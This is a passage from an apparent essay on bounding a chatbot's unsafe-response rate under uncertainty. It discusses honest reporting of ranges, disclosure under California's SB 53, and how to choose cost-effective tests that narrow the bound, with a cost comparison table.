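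A second complaint is that a range can justify any decision. An operator that wants to release the chatbot can cite minimax regret, and one that doesn't can cite the worst case. This is a weakness when the range includes the point at which the decision changes. If the whole range lies on one side of that point, only one choice is reasonable. For example, if θ were certainly between 0.19% and 3.4%, releasing the chatbot would be better than holding it back at every value in the range.

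An operator has as much freedom with a single figure as with a range, but its choices are harder to see. It can choose assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion, which Manski lists as a bad practice. With a published range, anyone can ask which decision rule the operator used and how bad it thinks a failure would be. The remedy is for the operator to commit to both before the test. Mowshowitz doubts that AI companies would keep such commitments. He expects that if a model crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold.

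The hardest complaint to answer is that wide bounds penalise honest developers. If a rival advertises a failure rate of 0.2% based on the same kind of test, customers may not read far enough to learn why this company reports 7.4%. Publishing the whole table helps, because its first row is the rival's figure. A careful customer can ask the rival how many responses its judge failed to score, and count every one as unsafe if the rival won't answer.

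Narrow claims are also easier to refute. If the rival's failure rate were 0.2%, a random sample of 600 live responses would contain five or more unsafe ones less than 1% of the time. But to test the claim this way, someone outside the company has to be able to take that sample.

Most customers won't do any of this, so the penalty will remain until everyone has to report in the same form. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is a step in that direction. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. In carrying out the law, California still has to decide how much detail companies must provide. Requiring them to report missing labels and measured detection rates would remove much of the advantage of a misleadingly narrow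 claim.

### Choosing the next test

A company with a limited budget should compare tests by how far each would narrow the bound for its cost. Suppose it costs $5 to have someone review a response, and another $20 to collect a realistic prompt from the new country. Running and judging another 10,000 logged prompts costs $200. If every test goes well, the options compare as follows:

| Next test | Cost | Next month's upper bound | Points narrowed per $100 |
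|---|---|---|---|
| Review 10 responses to prompts from the new country | $250 | 3.4% | 1.5 |
| Review 50 of the unscored responses | $250 | 5.3% | 0.7 |
| Try the judge on 15 more known unsafe responses | $75 | 7.1% | 0.03 |
| Run another 10,000 logged prompts | $200 | 7.1% | 0.03 |

Testing another 10,000 logged prompts is the most obvious way to extend the main test, but it would reduce only that test's sampling error, which the bounds in the table leave out. Ten prompts from the new country would be more than 40 times as effective per dollar.

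The ranking changes as results come in. Once the first ten new-country responses are found safe, ten more would lower the bound by only 0.6 points for $250, while scoring the unscored responses would still lower it by 1.8 points. Together, the first ten new-country responses and the unscored responses bring the bound down from 7.1% to 1.6% for $500.

Narrowing the bound is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. Reviewing the unscored responses first would bring the bound to 5.3%, still too high for an operator with a 5% limit. The new-country test alone could bring it below the limit. Suppose the company divides its 5% allowance for error into 1% for the traffic sample, 2% for the judge and 2% for the new country, and the judge has caught all of 18 known unsafe responses. If all ten new-country responses are safe, the company can claim a failure rate of at most 4.1% with 95% confidence.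 One unsafe response raises this to 4.8%, and two raise it above the limit. If the chatbot fails on 10% of prompts from the new country, the test has about a 74% chance of finding at most one unsafe response.

None of these tests makes it more certain that the chatbot behaves with users as it did in the test. The company has to observe real use to become more certain of that. Reviewing 600 responses from a pilot would cost $3,000, six times as much as the two best tests together.
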